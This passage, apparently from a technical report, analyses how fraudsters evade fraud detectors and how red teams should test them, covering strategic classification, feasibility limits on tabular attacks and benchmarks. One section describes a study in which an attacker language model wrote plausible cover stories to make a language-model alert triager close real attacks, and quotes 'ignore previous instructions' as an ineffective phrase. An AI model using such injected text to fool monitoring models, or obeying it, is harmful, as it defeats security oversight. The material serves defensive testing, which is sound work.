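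Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the customer has used this device before, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given input can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so every known method can require an enormous search in the worst case. But the attacker doesn't need to answer that question to find a disguise. When all changes are equally difficult to make, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest possible one, using a polynomial number of queries.

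A polynomial number of attempts can still require many stolen cards. With 30 inputs and 15 attempts on each, the search takes 450 live attempts. The attacker also has to know what the inputs are and control all of them, which Lowd and Meek call an idealisation. Many fraud models are sets of trees, which the linear proof doesn't cover.

An attacker who trains a surrogate model on the detector's verdicts can avoid most live attempts. The verdicts do not have to come from the attacker's own cases. A loan applicant can learn from friends who applied, and a gang can pool its members' histories. However, the surrogate may be wrong near the detector's threshold, where accuracy matters most.

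The crudest method is trial and error across many accounts. Each member of a gang tries something slightly different and the others copy whatever worked, so nobody needs a model of the detector. As with plain repetition, a small chance of success per try adds up over many accounts. This method probably accounts for more real fraud than the other two, although this is a guess.

### Classification as a game

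An attacker who can find a disguise may still decide that it costs too much. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built this into a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a malicious case through, and makes them only if

cost of the changes < value of passing − value of being caught.

If a successful purchase is worth $500 to a thief and a failed one loses a $20 card, a disguise that turns failure into success is worth buying for anything under $520. The designer works out which disguises the thief would choose and builds a classifier for the disguised cases. In experiments on spam, this approach sometimes greatly outperformed a classifier that ignored the adversary.

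Their paper also explains why ordinary retraining doesn't fully solve the problem. Methods for handling *drift*, meaning data that changes over time, assume that the change is independent of the classifier. That holds for Christmas shopping, but not for thieves who move to smaller orders because the bank has started checking large ones, and who will move again after the next update.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything about the other, including the model and the costs. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues kept much of this assumption and applied it to people who aren't necessarily criminals. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule. The other, the Contestant, may then change their own details at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant changes them only if doing so costs less than 2.

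"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents learn of the rule and buy more books. Suppose the true dividing line is 100 books and parents will buy up to 50 to get a child in. The school can then set the bar at 150. Only families that started with at least 100 books can reach it, so the school again admits the right pupils, but many suitable families have had to buy books they didn't want.

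A stricter threshold works for the school because suitable families game the rule too. It would work much less well for card payments, because honest customers don't adjust their shopping to the detector and more of their payments would be stopped. The model of Dalvi and colleagues fits card fraud better, since only malicious cases change in it. Loan applications and slightly padded claims fall between the two.

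Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", since the rule may leak and outsiders can often learn it from outcomes. Most later work nevertheless kept the published rule, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives it as the common formulation. An exception is Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, which studies people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule. They define the *price of opacity* as

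(error when people respond to their estimate) − (error when people respond to the true rule).

A positive price of opacity means that the firm would do better to publish its rule. Even a small error in estimating a secret rule can cause this. Suppose the school keeps its bar of 150 books secret and parents estimate it at 145. The estimate looks nearly perfect because few families naturally own between 145 and 149 books. But every family that buys books to qualify stops at 145, so the school rejects them all, including those it wanted. In experiments on loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price could be quite large, and that secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer outcomes to learn from.

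Secrecy can also help the bank, and in payment fraud it probably does, because the people who stop just short of the hidden threshold are mostly thieves, whom the bank wants to refuse. This work is therefore a stronger reason to doubt secrecy in lending, where good applicants are also guessing, than in card fraud.

### Attackers who see only the verdict

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) tested a verdict-only attack on models, including sets of decision trees, that classify tabular data resembling a bank's. The attack makes larger and larger changes until the verdict flips, bisects between the last failure and the first success, and then undoes as much of the change as it can. They report success rates consistently above 90% with few queries per case.

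A thief would have difficulty repeating this attack, because it also ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to the model's output. Calculating that ranking normally takes many runs of the model, so an attacker who sees only live verdicts would need a surrogate model or far more attempts. The attack's basic measure of success also counts any change of verdict, including from honest to suspicious, which doesn't help a fraudster.

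A computer security study from November 2026 is a closer match to claims handling. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's logs with staged attacks hidden in them. Software raised alerts, and a language model read the events behind each alert and decided whether to close it or leave it for a human analyst. A second language model played the attacker and could write text into the fields a real intruder would control, such as the justification for an access request. After each attempt, it received only the verdict before trying again.

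The two target models were Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which is small and cheap, and the stronger Gemini 4. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks unprompted, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28. The attacker worked on the rest.

| Target | Cases attacked | Closed after 1 attempt | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17% | Not tried |

Feedback clearly helped attackers against the weaker model, but three further attempts gained nothing against the stronger one. The numbers are small. The 56% figure is 15 cases out of 27, which is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 72%.

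The texts that worked were plausible cover stories and contained no orders to the model. Fixed strings such as "ignore previous instructions" had almost no effect, so both models would have passed a test limited to those. Canale also tried a rule that let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the software had not rated the risk as very high. That cut the attacker's success rate to 30% after eight attempts on flash-lite and 8% after four on Gemini 4.

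Canale then tested Gemini 4 as the last step of a complete system, after other software had combined evidence from many logs. The attacker had four rounds on each of seven attacks and failed to hide any of them. It got the alert closed twice, but each time another alert remained that the attacker's text couldn't reach. Seven attacks is a very small sample, and on fresh simulated data the model closed alerts for some attacks even when no one was trying to fool it.

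Some texts also worked on a model they were not written for. Canale replayed them against a third model, trained specially for the task. That model had closed 5 of 34 attacks when they were unaltered, and it closed 11 when the attacker could choose among the old texts.

A claims department that uses a language model to read claimants' written accounts has the same weakness, because claimants can revise their accounts when the insurer objects. Dishonest claimants already invent cover stories. Card payments contain little free text, so the attack hardly applies to them.

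The consequences of a failed attempt differ even more. The targets classified the case as malicious on more than 80% of attempts, but the experiment let the attacker keep trying. If an insurer referred a claim to an investigator at the first such verdict, the attacker would be limited to the first-attempt success rates of 22% and 17%, plus perhaps a few more successes under other names. The study is also one author's work on simulated data, so its percentages shouldn't be used to estimate insurance fraud.

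### Do real fraudsters probe?

Most of the public evidence comes from companies with an interest in what it shows. Butler and colleagues at Amazon report that fraudulent orders cluster just below the threshold for investigation. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, a product manager at Entersekt says that attackers probe a bank's controls, watch for a successful login or a flagged payment, and return to the weakest point. He gives no counts, and Entersekt sells banks authentication systems meant to stop such attacks.

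The clustering Amazon describes can also occur when fraudsters know nothing about the threshold. Frauds tend to have high scores, and those above the threshold go to investigators, so the ones that slip through all score below it, most of them only slightly. A firm could test whether fraudsters are learning by moving the threshold, unannounced, for a random part of its traffic. If the scores of frauds in that traffic shift with the threshold over the next few weeks, fraudsters are learning where it is.

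Entersekt also reports growth in attacks in which criminals try card numbers that begin with a particular bank's digits. This probing produces huge numbers of attempts, but it mostly reveals which cards are live. A bank that counted every attempt as a search for its fraud threshold would badly overestimate how sophisticated its attackers are.

Ghalme and colleagues describe an example from credit scoring rather than fraud. A campaign in Germany asked members of the public to donate their data so that it could reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, the national credit bureau. This shows that outsiders can organise to pool a system's outputs, at least when doing so is legal.

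Fraudsters probably notice declines and change what they do. It is much less clear whether many of them search for thresholds systematically. Court records of how gangs worked, or card-network data on sequences of linked attempts, would be better evidence than more statements from vendors.

### Making the outputs less informative

The simplest countermeasure is to give every refusal the same wording and timing. This removes the side channels, but attackers can still see whether each attempt was refused, so the ten-step search still works. It also annoys honest customers. They can't tell a mistyped number from a suspected fraud, so they don't know whether to try again, and some will ring the bank.

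Randomising verdicts slows an attacker's search, but it also stops many more honest payments. Suppose the example bank, with its million payments, reversed 10% of all verdicts at random. Recall would fall from 80% to 74%, and the bank would stop about 104,000 honest payments instead of 4,995. The thief's search would take only two to five times longer.

Varying the threshold a little makes more sense, so that only borderline cases get a random outcome. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that most of the security games studied earlier, such as those in intrusion detection, have an equilibrium in which the players randomise, and that this justifies random defences. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a case where noise in the measured inputs removes the incentive to cheat even though the rule is public.

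For example, suppose a purchase is worth $500 to a thief, and the bank adds random noise with a standard deviation of 50 points to the score. Lowering the score by one point then raises the chance of passing by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $4. If each point costs more than that to remove, the thief does best to change nothing. Without noise, a thief one point over the threshold would pay up to $500 to remove that point. But the noise causes mistakes near the threshold, and the bank has to explain why it treated two identical customers differently.

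*Probe detection* looks for sequences of attempts that resemble a search. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) realistically assumes that attackers may hide their probes among ordinary queries or spread them over several accounts, so the defender may see only some of them. Canale's result is mildly encouraging, because an attacker who sets off an alarm on four attempts in five is easy to notice if somebody connects the attempts. But honest customers also retry declined payments, often with another card or a smaller amount, so a bank that treated every retry as a probe would penalize customers whose payments it had wrongly declined.

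Connecting attempts across accounts looks like the most valuable of these measures, because it reduces the number of flags a gang can trigger before it is stopped. But it requires collecting and keeping more data about everyone, and a single bank sees only the attempts made against it.

The last countermeasure is to change the detector faster than attackers can learn it. Amazon's system adjusts how much it trusts each of its risk modules whenever it learns how an order turned out. Orders near the decision line count for more, with a weight of

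β·e^(−αD),

where D is the distance from the line and α and β are settings. With α at 1, an order two units away has about 14% of the influence of one on the line. If fraudsters really do gather there, the system learns most from exactly those orders. It can also discount older observations. Butler and colleagues report a visible fall in losses, which is again the company's own account.

Fast updating has limits. The bank's labels arrive weeks late, while a thief learns from a decline in seconds. Orders near the decision threshold are also the most likely to be mislabeled, so giving them extra weight magnifies errors. An attacker who understood the scheme could feed it misleading orders.

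### Reasons for customers and silence for suspects

A bank can't always withhold the reasons for its decisions. US credit rules require lenders to state their main reasons for rejecting an application, although routine refusals at the point of sale are exempt. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant, fully automated decisions. Reasons let honest applicants correct errors or contest the outcome, and work on opacity suggests that people with the fewest contacts need them most.

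A lender's refusal letter gives its reasons to dishonest applicants as well as honest ones. A refusal without reasons gives the applicant one yes-or-no answer. If the lender picks four reasons from a standard list of 20, there are 4,845 possible letters, so a letter could carry as much information as twelve yes-or-no answers. In practice it will carry less, since some reasons usually appear together and many concern income or debts that the applicant can't easily fake. But a fraudster who reads "we could not confirm your employer" learns which part of the story to fix. Lenders can reveal less by using broader wording, but the reasons are then less useful to honest applicants.

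Money laundering law, by contrast, generally forbids a bank to let a customer know that it has reported them to the authorities on suspicion. American law forbids banks to reveal such reports, and British law makes it a crime for staff to disclose one where that could harm an investigation. Lawyers call such a disclosure *tipping off*. The bank may have to hold a payment for days while its staff give the customer vague answers.

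These duties conflict. If a bank explains every ordinary refusal promptly and in detail, a customer who gets only vague answers can guess that the bank suspects them. Silence protects an investigation only if the bank is also slow and vague with some customers it doesn't suspect, which is unfair to them. Changing the detector's settings won't remove this conflict, and firms will settle it differently depending on the product and the country.

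The attacker in a test should receive every message a real customer would get, including refusal letters and requests for documents, and at the same speed. If the bank withholds the letters, the results will reflect a level of secrecy that it doesn't have in practice. The number of attempts the attacker may make is a separate design choice.

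## Which changes an attacker can make to a payment or a claim

A thief whose payment fails has to change something before trying again, and much of what a classifier looks at is beyond the thief's reach. Tests borrowed from image research ignore this. They let the attacker change any input, as long as every change is small:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i,

where x is the original case, x′ the altered one and ε the limit. For a photograph the rule is sensible. All pixels are numbers on the same scale, whoever uploads the picture controls every one of them, and with a small enough ε nobody can see the difference.

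A rule that allows only small changes is poorly suited to payments. It excludes cutting an order from $500 to $50, which a thief can do easily, and allows adding a week to the age of a customer's account, which is impossible. It also produces meaningless values in fields that aren't quantities. Models usually store a category as a row of ones and zeros, known as *one-hot encoding*, so Visa might be (1, 0, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1, 0). A small change could turn the Visa row into (0.9, 0.1, 0), which doesn't represent any real card.

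Some fields are also calculated from others. The monthly instalment on a loan of A dollars, at a monthly interest rate r over t months, is

A·r·(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months is $332.14. An attack that lowers only the instalment, to $300, produces a loan that no lender offers. To pay $300 a month at the same rate and term, a borrower has to borrow about $9,032.

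One way to deal with impossible records is to give them less weight. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that does this and tries it on network intrusion data. A successful attack gets full weight up to a certain distance from the original record and only a tenth of that weight at twice the distance, with extra penalties for broken categories. This seems a poor fit for fraud, because an impossible payment shouldn't count at all, and the cut from $500 to $50 is possible even though it is far from the original.

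### Four conditions

For fraud, it makes more sense to call a change *feasible* if it meets four conditions:

1. Control: the attacker can bring the change about, directly or through something else they control.
2. Consistency: the altered record could really arise, with valid types, correct sums and no contradiction with other records.
3. Cost: the attacker can afford the money, time and risk that the change takes.
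4. Preserved gain: the fraud is still worth committing afterwards.

Let g be what the fraud brings in after the change, c the cost of the change, p the chance of passing and k the loss if the detector flags the case. The last condition then requires

p·g − c − (1 − p)·k > 0.

The third condition is separate because some fraudsters can't raise c even when the investment would pay off.

### The $500 shoes again

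In the earlier example, the seller's detector scored a 3 a.m. order for $500 shoes at 0.2, above the 0.14 threshold for an order of that size. Suppose the thief can resell goods for 60% of their price, or $300 for the shoes.

| Field | Can the thief change it? | What has to change with it | Cost and effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | The ratio of this order to the card's usual order | A cheaper order brings in less |
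| Hour | Yes, by waiting | The time since the card's last payment | The owner may block the card first |
| Type of goods | Yes | The price range for such goods | Groceries are hard to resell |
| Device | Partly | Network address, language and time zone | The price of imitating the owner's device |
| Delivery address | Yes | The distance from the billing address | If the shoes go to the owner's home, the owner gets them |
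| Card's average order | Barely | The number of recent orders | Many small purchases, any of which may alert the owner |
| Age of the customer's account | No | | |
| Seller's internal risk scores | No | | |

At a score of 0.2, the largest single order that would ship is just under $210, which would bring the thief about $125. Waiting until the afternoon might be better. If there is a 10% chance that the owner blocks the card in the meantime, waiting lowers the thief's expected return from $300 to $270, which is still well above $125, provided the later hour brings the score below 0.14. An attack program given only the model can't determine which of these disguises a thief would prefer, so the tester has to supply the resale value and the risk of a blocked card.

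### A padded repair bill

For example, a driver might have a real dent that costs $1,200 to repair and find a garage willing to write a $3,000 estimate, for ten hours' work at $90 an hour and $2,100 of parts. The fraud would be worth $1,800 before the garage takes its share.

The driver can lower the total, but the hours and parts still have to add up to it, and cutting it to $2,400 loses the driver a third of the gain. The driver can switch to a garage with a cleaner record only if that garage is also willing to lie. The driver can misstate the date of the accident without giving up any money, but the date has to agree with the photographs and the other driver's account. The driver can't change the number of earlier claims, because it is in the insurer's records.

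Nobody can change the age of a policy after the accident, but someone who plans to stage an accident can hold the policy for six more months first. At $100 a month, waiting costs $600, a third of the gain, or nothing extra if the driver needed insurance anyway. The fields an attacker controls therefore depend on how far ahead the attacker plans, and a threat model has to specify how much time the attacker has to prepare.

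### An attack that fools the model but could not occur

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression model trained on a widely used public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. With full access to the model, the researchers moved every input by the same amount in whichever direction lowered the fraud score. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

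To protect cardholders, the dataset's publishers replaced every field except time and amount with 28 *principal components*, each a weighted mixture of the original fields. In one successful attack that Fok and colleagues print in full, the payment's time changes by 2.2 seconds, its amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53, and each of the 28 components rises or falls by 2.2.

The first two changes are easy to make. But to shift the components, a thief would need a real payment whose hidden details produce all 28 new values at once, and nobody outside the original project knows those details. Some may describe the cardholder's past. The changes are also large. The last component has a standard deviation of about 0.33 in the public file, and this attack moves it by more than six standard deviations. The experiment shows that the model is fragile, but it can't show that a thief could exploit this.

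Fok and colleagues then gave the 36 successful forgeries to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and 34 of them got past it too. Their reported transfer rate of 94% comes from these 36 and leaves out the frauds that had already failed against the first model. Of the roughly 90 frauds they used in the attack, about 38% got past both models.

### Decision trees under attack

Decision trees have no useful gradient for an attack to follow, but they can still be easy to fool by other means. If the trees split amounts at $100 and $400, they treat $399 the same as $101, so the attacker needs to consider only one value in each interval, the one that loses the attacker the least money.

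Cartella and colleagues, whose test on a production system was mentioned earlier, also ran an experiment on public data. They used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 bad risks as frauds. The model was XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees in sequence. It correctly rejected 82 applications in the test data. The researchers then tried to get these accepted with three ready-made attack programs that need only the model's outputs.

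At first, all three programs failed completely. They treated any score below 0.5 as acceptance, but this model's threshold was 0.192, so they stopped too early. A tester who accepted this result would have reported perfect robustness. Once the researchers entered the right threshold, every attack succeeded, but 87% of the values that one program produced were impossible, such as fractions in yes-or-no fields. The success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers made the programs correct impossible values at every step, and when they later also froze four fields, including age and credit history.

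These rules cover only part of the first two conditions. They don't require the fields to agree with each other, and this matters in their best example, where changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. According to the dataset's codebook, the status changed from an account with less than 200 marks to no account. The bank that holds the account would detect this, though another bank might not.

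The researchers also tried to avoid changing fields that a human investigator would look at, which they assumed were ten of the twenty. They gave the program a larger penalty for changing those fields, which cut the number of such changes in one attack from 592 to 214. This is a crude form of the cost condition, and it accounts for the possibility that a suspicious investigator is a bigger obstacle than the model.

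On credit card applications, Kazoom and colleagues report success rates of about 96% against XGBoost, CatBoost (a similar program) and a random forest, with at most ten rounds per case. Against a decision tree on the same task, they report that their attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with only 32% for an older attack. The weaker attack had made the model look strong, as happened with defences in image research that were later broken. Kazoom and colleagues say their attack respects valid ranges, categories and business rules, but the dataset they cite replaces field names and values with meaningless symbols, so it is hard to see how anyone could have checked a business rule.

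### How often researchers enforce realistic rules

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that introduced attacks on models for tabular data. Of these, 44 dealt with feasibility in some way. Values stayed within valid types and ranges in 38 studies, 33 left unchanged any fields that the attacker can't change, 28 preserved relations between fields, and only 13 did all three.

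Even those 13 may provide little information about cost or gain. Only one study in the review measured success by the money a bank lost, and 34 still used image-style distances as a goal of the attack. Only five of the 53 were specifically about finance. Twelve tested on just one dataset, although that can be reasonable for a study of a single application.

Some researchers rely on a model that generates realistic-looking records to keep the records consistent, which is risky. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules of the data.

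### Putting the rules inside the attack

A tester can enforce the rules either by letting the attack run freely and discarding invalid records afterwards, or by correcting the record at every step of the attack. The choice matters a great deal. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same neural networks, with full access to the model and the same limit on the size of the changes.

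On data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, their program recalculated the instalment after every step with the formula above. On two payment datasets, it returned each category to a single valid value. A further version also blocked all changes to fields an attacker couldn't influence, such as credit bureau records. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

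| Data | Invalid records removed afterwards | Rules applied during the attack | Rules applied and uncontrolled fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071 | 2,832 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17 | 13 |

A certifier who used the first method on the loan model would have found almost no valid attacks and could have passed the model. The program had found many ways to change the prediction, but nearly all of them broke the instalment formula. Freezing fields made the loan attack more successful, probably because the rules applied during the attack were incomplete and the frozen fields included some that the program had been changing in impossible ways.

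Zeng and colleagues measure how well each model ranks cases with the *PR-AUC*, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores roughly the share of bad cases. The loan model was not very good even before the attack, scoring 0.308 on data in which a fifth of the loans were bad. Under the attack with frozen fields, its score fell to 0.105, close to the lowest possible value, which a model gets by ranking every bad loan as safer than every good one. The score of the model for online payments barely changed, from 0.433 to 0.412, while that of the model for simulated payments fell from 0.626 to 0.501.

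The counts include any changed prediction, so some may be good loans that the attack made look bad, which no borrower would want. The loan data also record defaults rather than fraud, and most people who default aren't fraudsters.

An earlier benchmark gave similar results for loans. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attacked five kinds of neural network trained on more than 1.2 million Lending Club records, with nine rules linking the fields. The attack first followed gradients and, where that failed, ran a slower search that bred and selected altered records. Before the attack, the networks were 66% to 70% accurate. Under attack, four fell to 8% or less and the fifth fell to 54%.

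Adversarial training restored two of the networks to 63% and 70% under attack. A third reached only 10%, and two others became nearly useless even on unaltered loans. In FraudBench, adversarial training raised the loan model's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316. However, FraudBench used the same attack program for training and testing, so a different attacker might be more successful.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that, for normally trained models, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. An unrestricted attack can therefore rank models in the wrong order, so it cannot replace an attack that obeys the rules, even as a deliberately harsh test.

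Neither benchmark resolves this question for decision trees. TabularBench covers only neural networks. FraudBench includes XGBoost but tested it without building the rules into the attack. Its results also depended heavily on the attack program. On the anonymised card data from 2013, one program that used only the model's outputs left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, while another that needs only its verdicts reduced it to 0.002. The second program may have made larger changes. Each run also had only about ten frauds in its test set, because the researchers used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that.

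### Do real constraints make adaptive attacks impractical?

Despite these results, a bank could argue that adaptive testing isn't worth the trouble, because the high success rates assume control that no real attacker has. A thief controls only a few fields, and the model also uses years of history that the thief can't change. Lenders also check incomes and identities before they pay out.

Evidence supports this. On the online payments, freezing the uncontrolled fields cut the number of successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. In TabularBench's malware data, where the rules tie thousands of fields together, the attack hardly worked against any of the networks. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which attacked models of loans between private individuals, concedes that its attacks don't fully represent feasibility, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. The loan results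 above have the same weakness, since a borrower who overstates their income may have to produce a payslip.

But the loan models failed even with the rules enforced and the fields outside the attacker's control held fixed. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the fields the attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. Suppose a detector adds up to 60 points for the customer's history and up to 40 for the details of the order, and flags totals of 50 or more. If the history contributes 55 points, the order will be flagged whatever its details. If the history contributes 30, the attacker only has to bring the score for the details below 20.

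A stolen card's history may even help the thief, because the honest owner's long record of undisputed payments makes the card look safe. A mismatch between that history and the new order often exposes the thief, but the thief controls the new order.

The low figure for online payments may also be an underestimate. Alongside the realistic rules, Zeng and colleagues kept a limit of 0.1 on the change to each input, the kind of limit used for images. If the standard deviation of payments is $200, the attacker could change the amount by only $20. Categories couldn't change at all, because an entry of 1 could fall only to 0.9, and the program then restored the original category. A real thief can choose a different type of shop. The researchers call the limit a stress test, not a model of an attacker's costs.

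Evidence from production systems is scarce. Cartella and colleagues tested 44 altered transactions against one such system, which accepted 6 of them, a success rate of 13.6%. With so few transactions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The system gave 35 of the 44 a lower risk score than the originals. There is no sign that the attackers used the system's responses to improve their changes. Most of the other experiments attacked a single model without the investigators, device checks or transfer limits that a complete detector might include.

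So the objection holds for some detectors and fails for others, and nobody can tell which without testing the particular detector. The test needs a list of every input, with who controls it and what it depends on. A certifier should check that list as carefully as the attack. In the online payment experiment, the choice of which fields to freeze changed the number of successful attacks by a factor of more than twenty, and a vendor could get a good result by declaring that attackers can't change a few more fields.

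### Photographs, invoices and billing codes

Claimants control much more of their evidence than card thieves do, because they supply most of it. None of the experiments above used claims photographs, invoices or billing codes, and Dyrmishi and colleagues don't list insurance claims among their applications. Judging how well the objection applies to claims therefore mostly means reasoning from how claims work.

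Image researchers assume that an attacker can alter every pixel, and this is true of claim photographs, since a claimant can edit the file before uploading it. But an invisible change is little use to a claimant who wants to show damage that isn't there. That claimant has to make the damage look real and, separately, hide the traces of editing from any software that checks for them.

Image generators have made it easy to fake a single picture of damage. Faking a set is harder if the insurer asks for several angles, because the dent, the reflections and the number plate have to match in all of them. To hide the editing, the claimant can save the picture at lower quality, take a screenshot of it or send it through a messaging app. All of these can remove traces of editing and the camera's record of when and where the picture was taken. Honest claimants do the same things, so an insurer that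 treats them as signs of fraud will flag many honest people.

A forgery detector can also fail on images from a generator its developers never used. In the closest measured result, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far (described earlier), a detector of doctored pictures did much worse against an unfamiliar attack on one image collection and better on another. Those pictures had been altered to fool a classifier, so we can't assume the result applies to images of invented dents. It does suggest testing with generators and editing tools the vendor hasn't seen, and repeating the test after compression, resizing and screenshots.

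Someone forging an invoice or medical record has to get details such as the sums, the tax, the garage's registration number or the dates of treatment right. A colluding garage doesn't need to forge anything, because it can issue a genuine invoice that falsely describes the work. Software that looks for signs of tampering won't find any, so the insurer would have to inspect the car or compare the garage's prices with those of other garages.

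Billing codes give the fraudster the most freedom. Clinics describe each treatment to a health insurer with a standard code, and the insurer runs checks, such as whether the treatment matches the diagnosis. A clinic that sees which combinations the insurer refuses can learn to submit the ones the insurer pays. Suppose a short appointment pays $80 and a long one $130, and the insurer investigates clinics that bill more than 40% of appointments as long. A clinic with 1,000 appointments, 200 of them actually long, could bill 390 as long and collect an extra $9,500.

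All four conditions are easy to meet here. The clinic writes both the codes and the notes that support them, the change takes a few minutes of typing, and the change itself produces the gain. No single claim has to look unusual, so a test that alters one claim at a time would miss this fraud. The tester has to play the clinic over several months and choose the codes for all its claims together. The test also needs honest clinics for comparison, since they too learn which codes get paid, and a detector that flags every clinic that codes carefully would wrongly flag them along with the fraudulent one.

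## How an adaptive red-team exercise is run

A *red team* is a group of testers who play the attacker under agreed rules. Against a fraud detector, they try to get frauds paid using only changes that a real fraudster could make. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks. However, the guide is voluntary, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept or explain how a bank should organise a test.

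In a survey also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) list good practices for testers, such as describing the attack's settings, disclosing the limits on queries and computing power, and reporting accuracy with and without an attack. They don't specify how high the limits should be, so a certifier has to work out much of the procedure alone. The order of the steps matters because an early mistake can make all the later results meaningless.

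### Defining the system and the attacker

The team starts by listing every control a fraudster would have to get past to take money. For a bank, this means the model, its thresholds, the fixed rules, the investigators and any parts bought from vendors, such as a device check. Testers who leave out the transfer limits will report thefts that the bank would have blocked, and they may miss the easiest attack if they leave out the investigators, for example when an overworked team approves cases it has no time to review. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence where possible, while looking for the one or two parts it depends on most.

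The next step is to write a threat model, and NIST's taxonomy is a useful checklist. It lists three broad attacker goals: disrupting a system, making it decide wrongly and extracting private information. It also lists six capabilities, namely control over the training data, labels, model, source code and submitted cases, and the ability to send queries. A dishonest claimant mainly wants a wrong decision, controls the submitted case and can send a few queries. If the insurer retrains on past claims, the claimant also has a little control over the training data, which is easy to overlook. Without a written threat model, the vendor can dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, with no agreed way to settle the dispute.

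The team then freezes the version by recording the model file, thresholds, rules and vendor software. If someone adjusts a threshold halfway through the test, the attackers' earlier observations will have come from a different version of the detector, and it is unclear which version the certificate would cover.

### Setting the attempts and the feedback

The testers choose how much each attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets and what the system returns after each one. The number of attempts varies widely between published tests. Nasr and colleagues mention a standard gradient attack on language models that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries) to tune one short string of text. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests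 AI systems that browse the web, allows 10 rounds.

A bank would learn nothing about card thieves from a test that allowed 256,000 live attempts, and a vendor could pass almost any test that allowed only three. The limit on live attempts applies to the gang as a whole and doesn't cover its offline computing.

The web-browsing test also shows that a budget of ten attempts can be generous or strict, depending on the other conditions. Its attacker could see some of the defences' explanations of their decisions, which most thieves can't. But it couldn't reuse what it had learned on one page when attacking the next, whereas a gang certainly would.

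### Building a safe copy

Attacking the live detector would mean filing false claims among real ones, so the team builds a copy with synthetic customers and attacks that. A made-up driver has no record at the credit bureau or in the industry's register of past claims, and the detector may flag the driver for that reason alone. The flag would then be counted as a success, even though the detector had only spotted a fake person. To prevent this, the team has to supply matching records for every outside source the detector consults.

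One check is to run several hundred old, unaltered claims through both the copy and the live system and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ, an input is probably missing.

Investigators need a realistic setting too. If half the cases they review are frauds, they will be far more suspicious than on a normal day. The team can mix the test cases with many honest ones and give investigators the usual time for each.

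### Attacking, checking and repairing

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the description and source code, looking for reasons why it might fail. They turned each reason into a hypothesis and tested it with the simplest attack they could, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. When an attack failed, they used what they had learned to design the next. A team that doesn't revise its attacks in this way is running a fixed-attack test. For a claims detector, a hypothesis might be that the model relies heavily on the garage's record, and the simplest attack is to resubmit the same claim through another garage.

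The team should keep a log of its failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, so readers could not see how it was found. The log also helps a certifier judge whether attacks failed because the detector is strong or because the red team made little effort.

A reviewer then has to check every reported success. Nasr and colleagues did this by hand to make sure their attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, a claim might crash the photo checker and get no score. The test software could count that as a pass, although the real insurer would send the claim to a clerk. The reviewer also has to confirm that the change was feasible and that the insurer would have paid before anything raised an alarm.

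After the repair, the red team attacks again from the beginning. Replaying the old attacks is useful but not enough, because they are fixed and the developer has already seen them. The team should also run honest cases through the detector during the attack. *APEX* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, reports that one rival defence became more cautious under adaptive attack, blocking more attacks but completing fewer legitimate tasks. A repaired fraud detector could likewise stop more honest customers.

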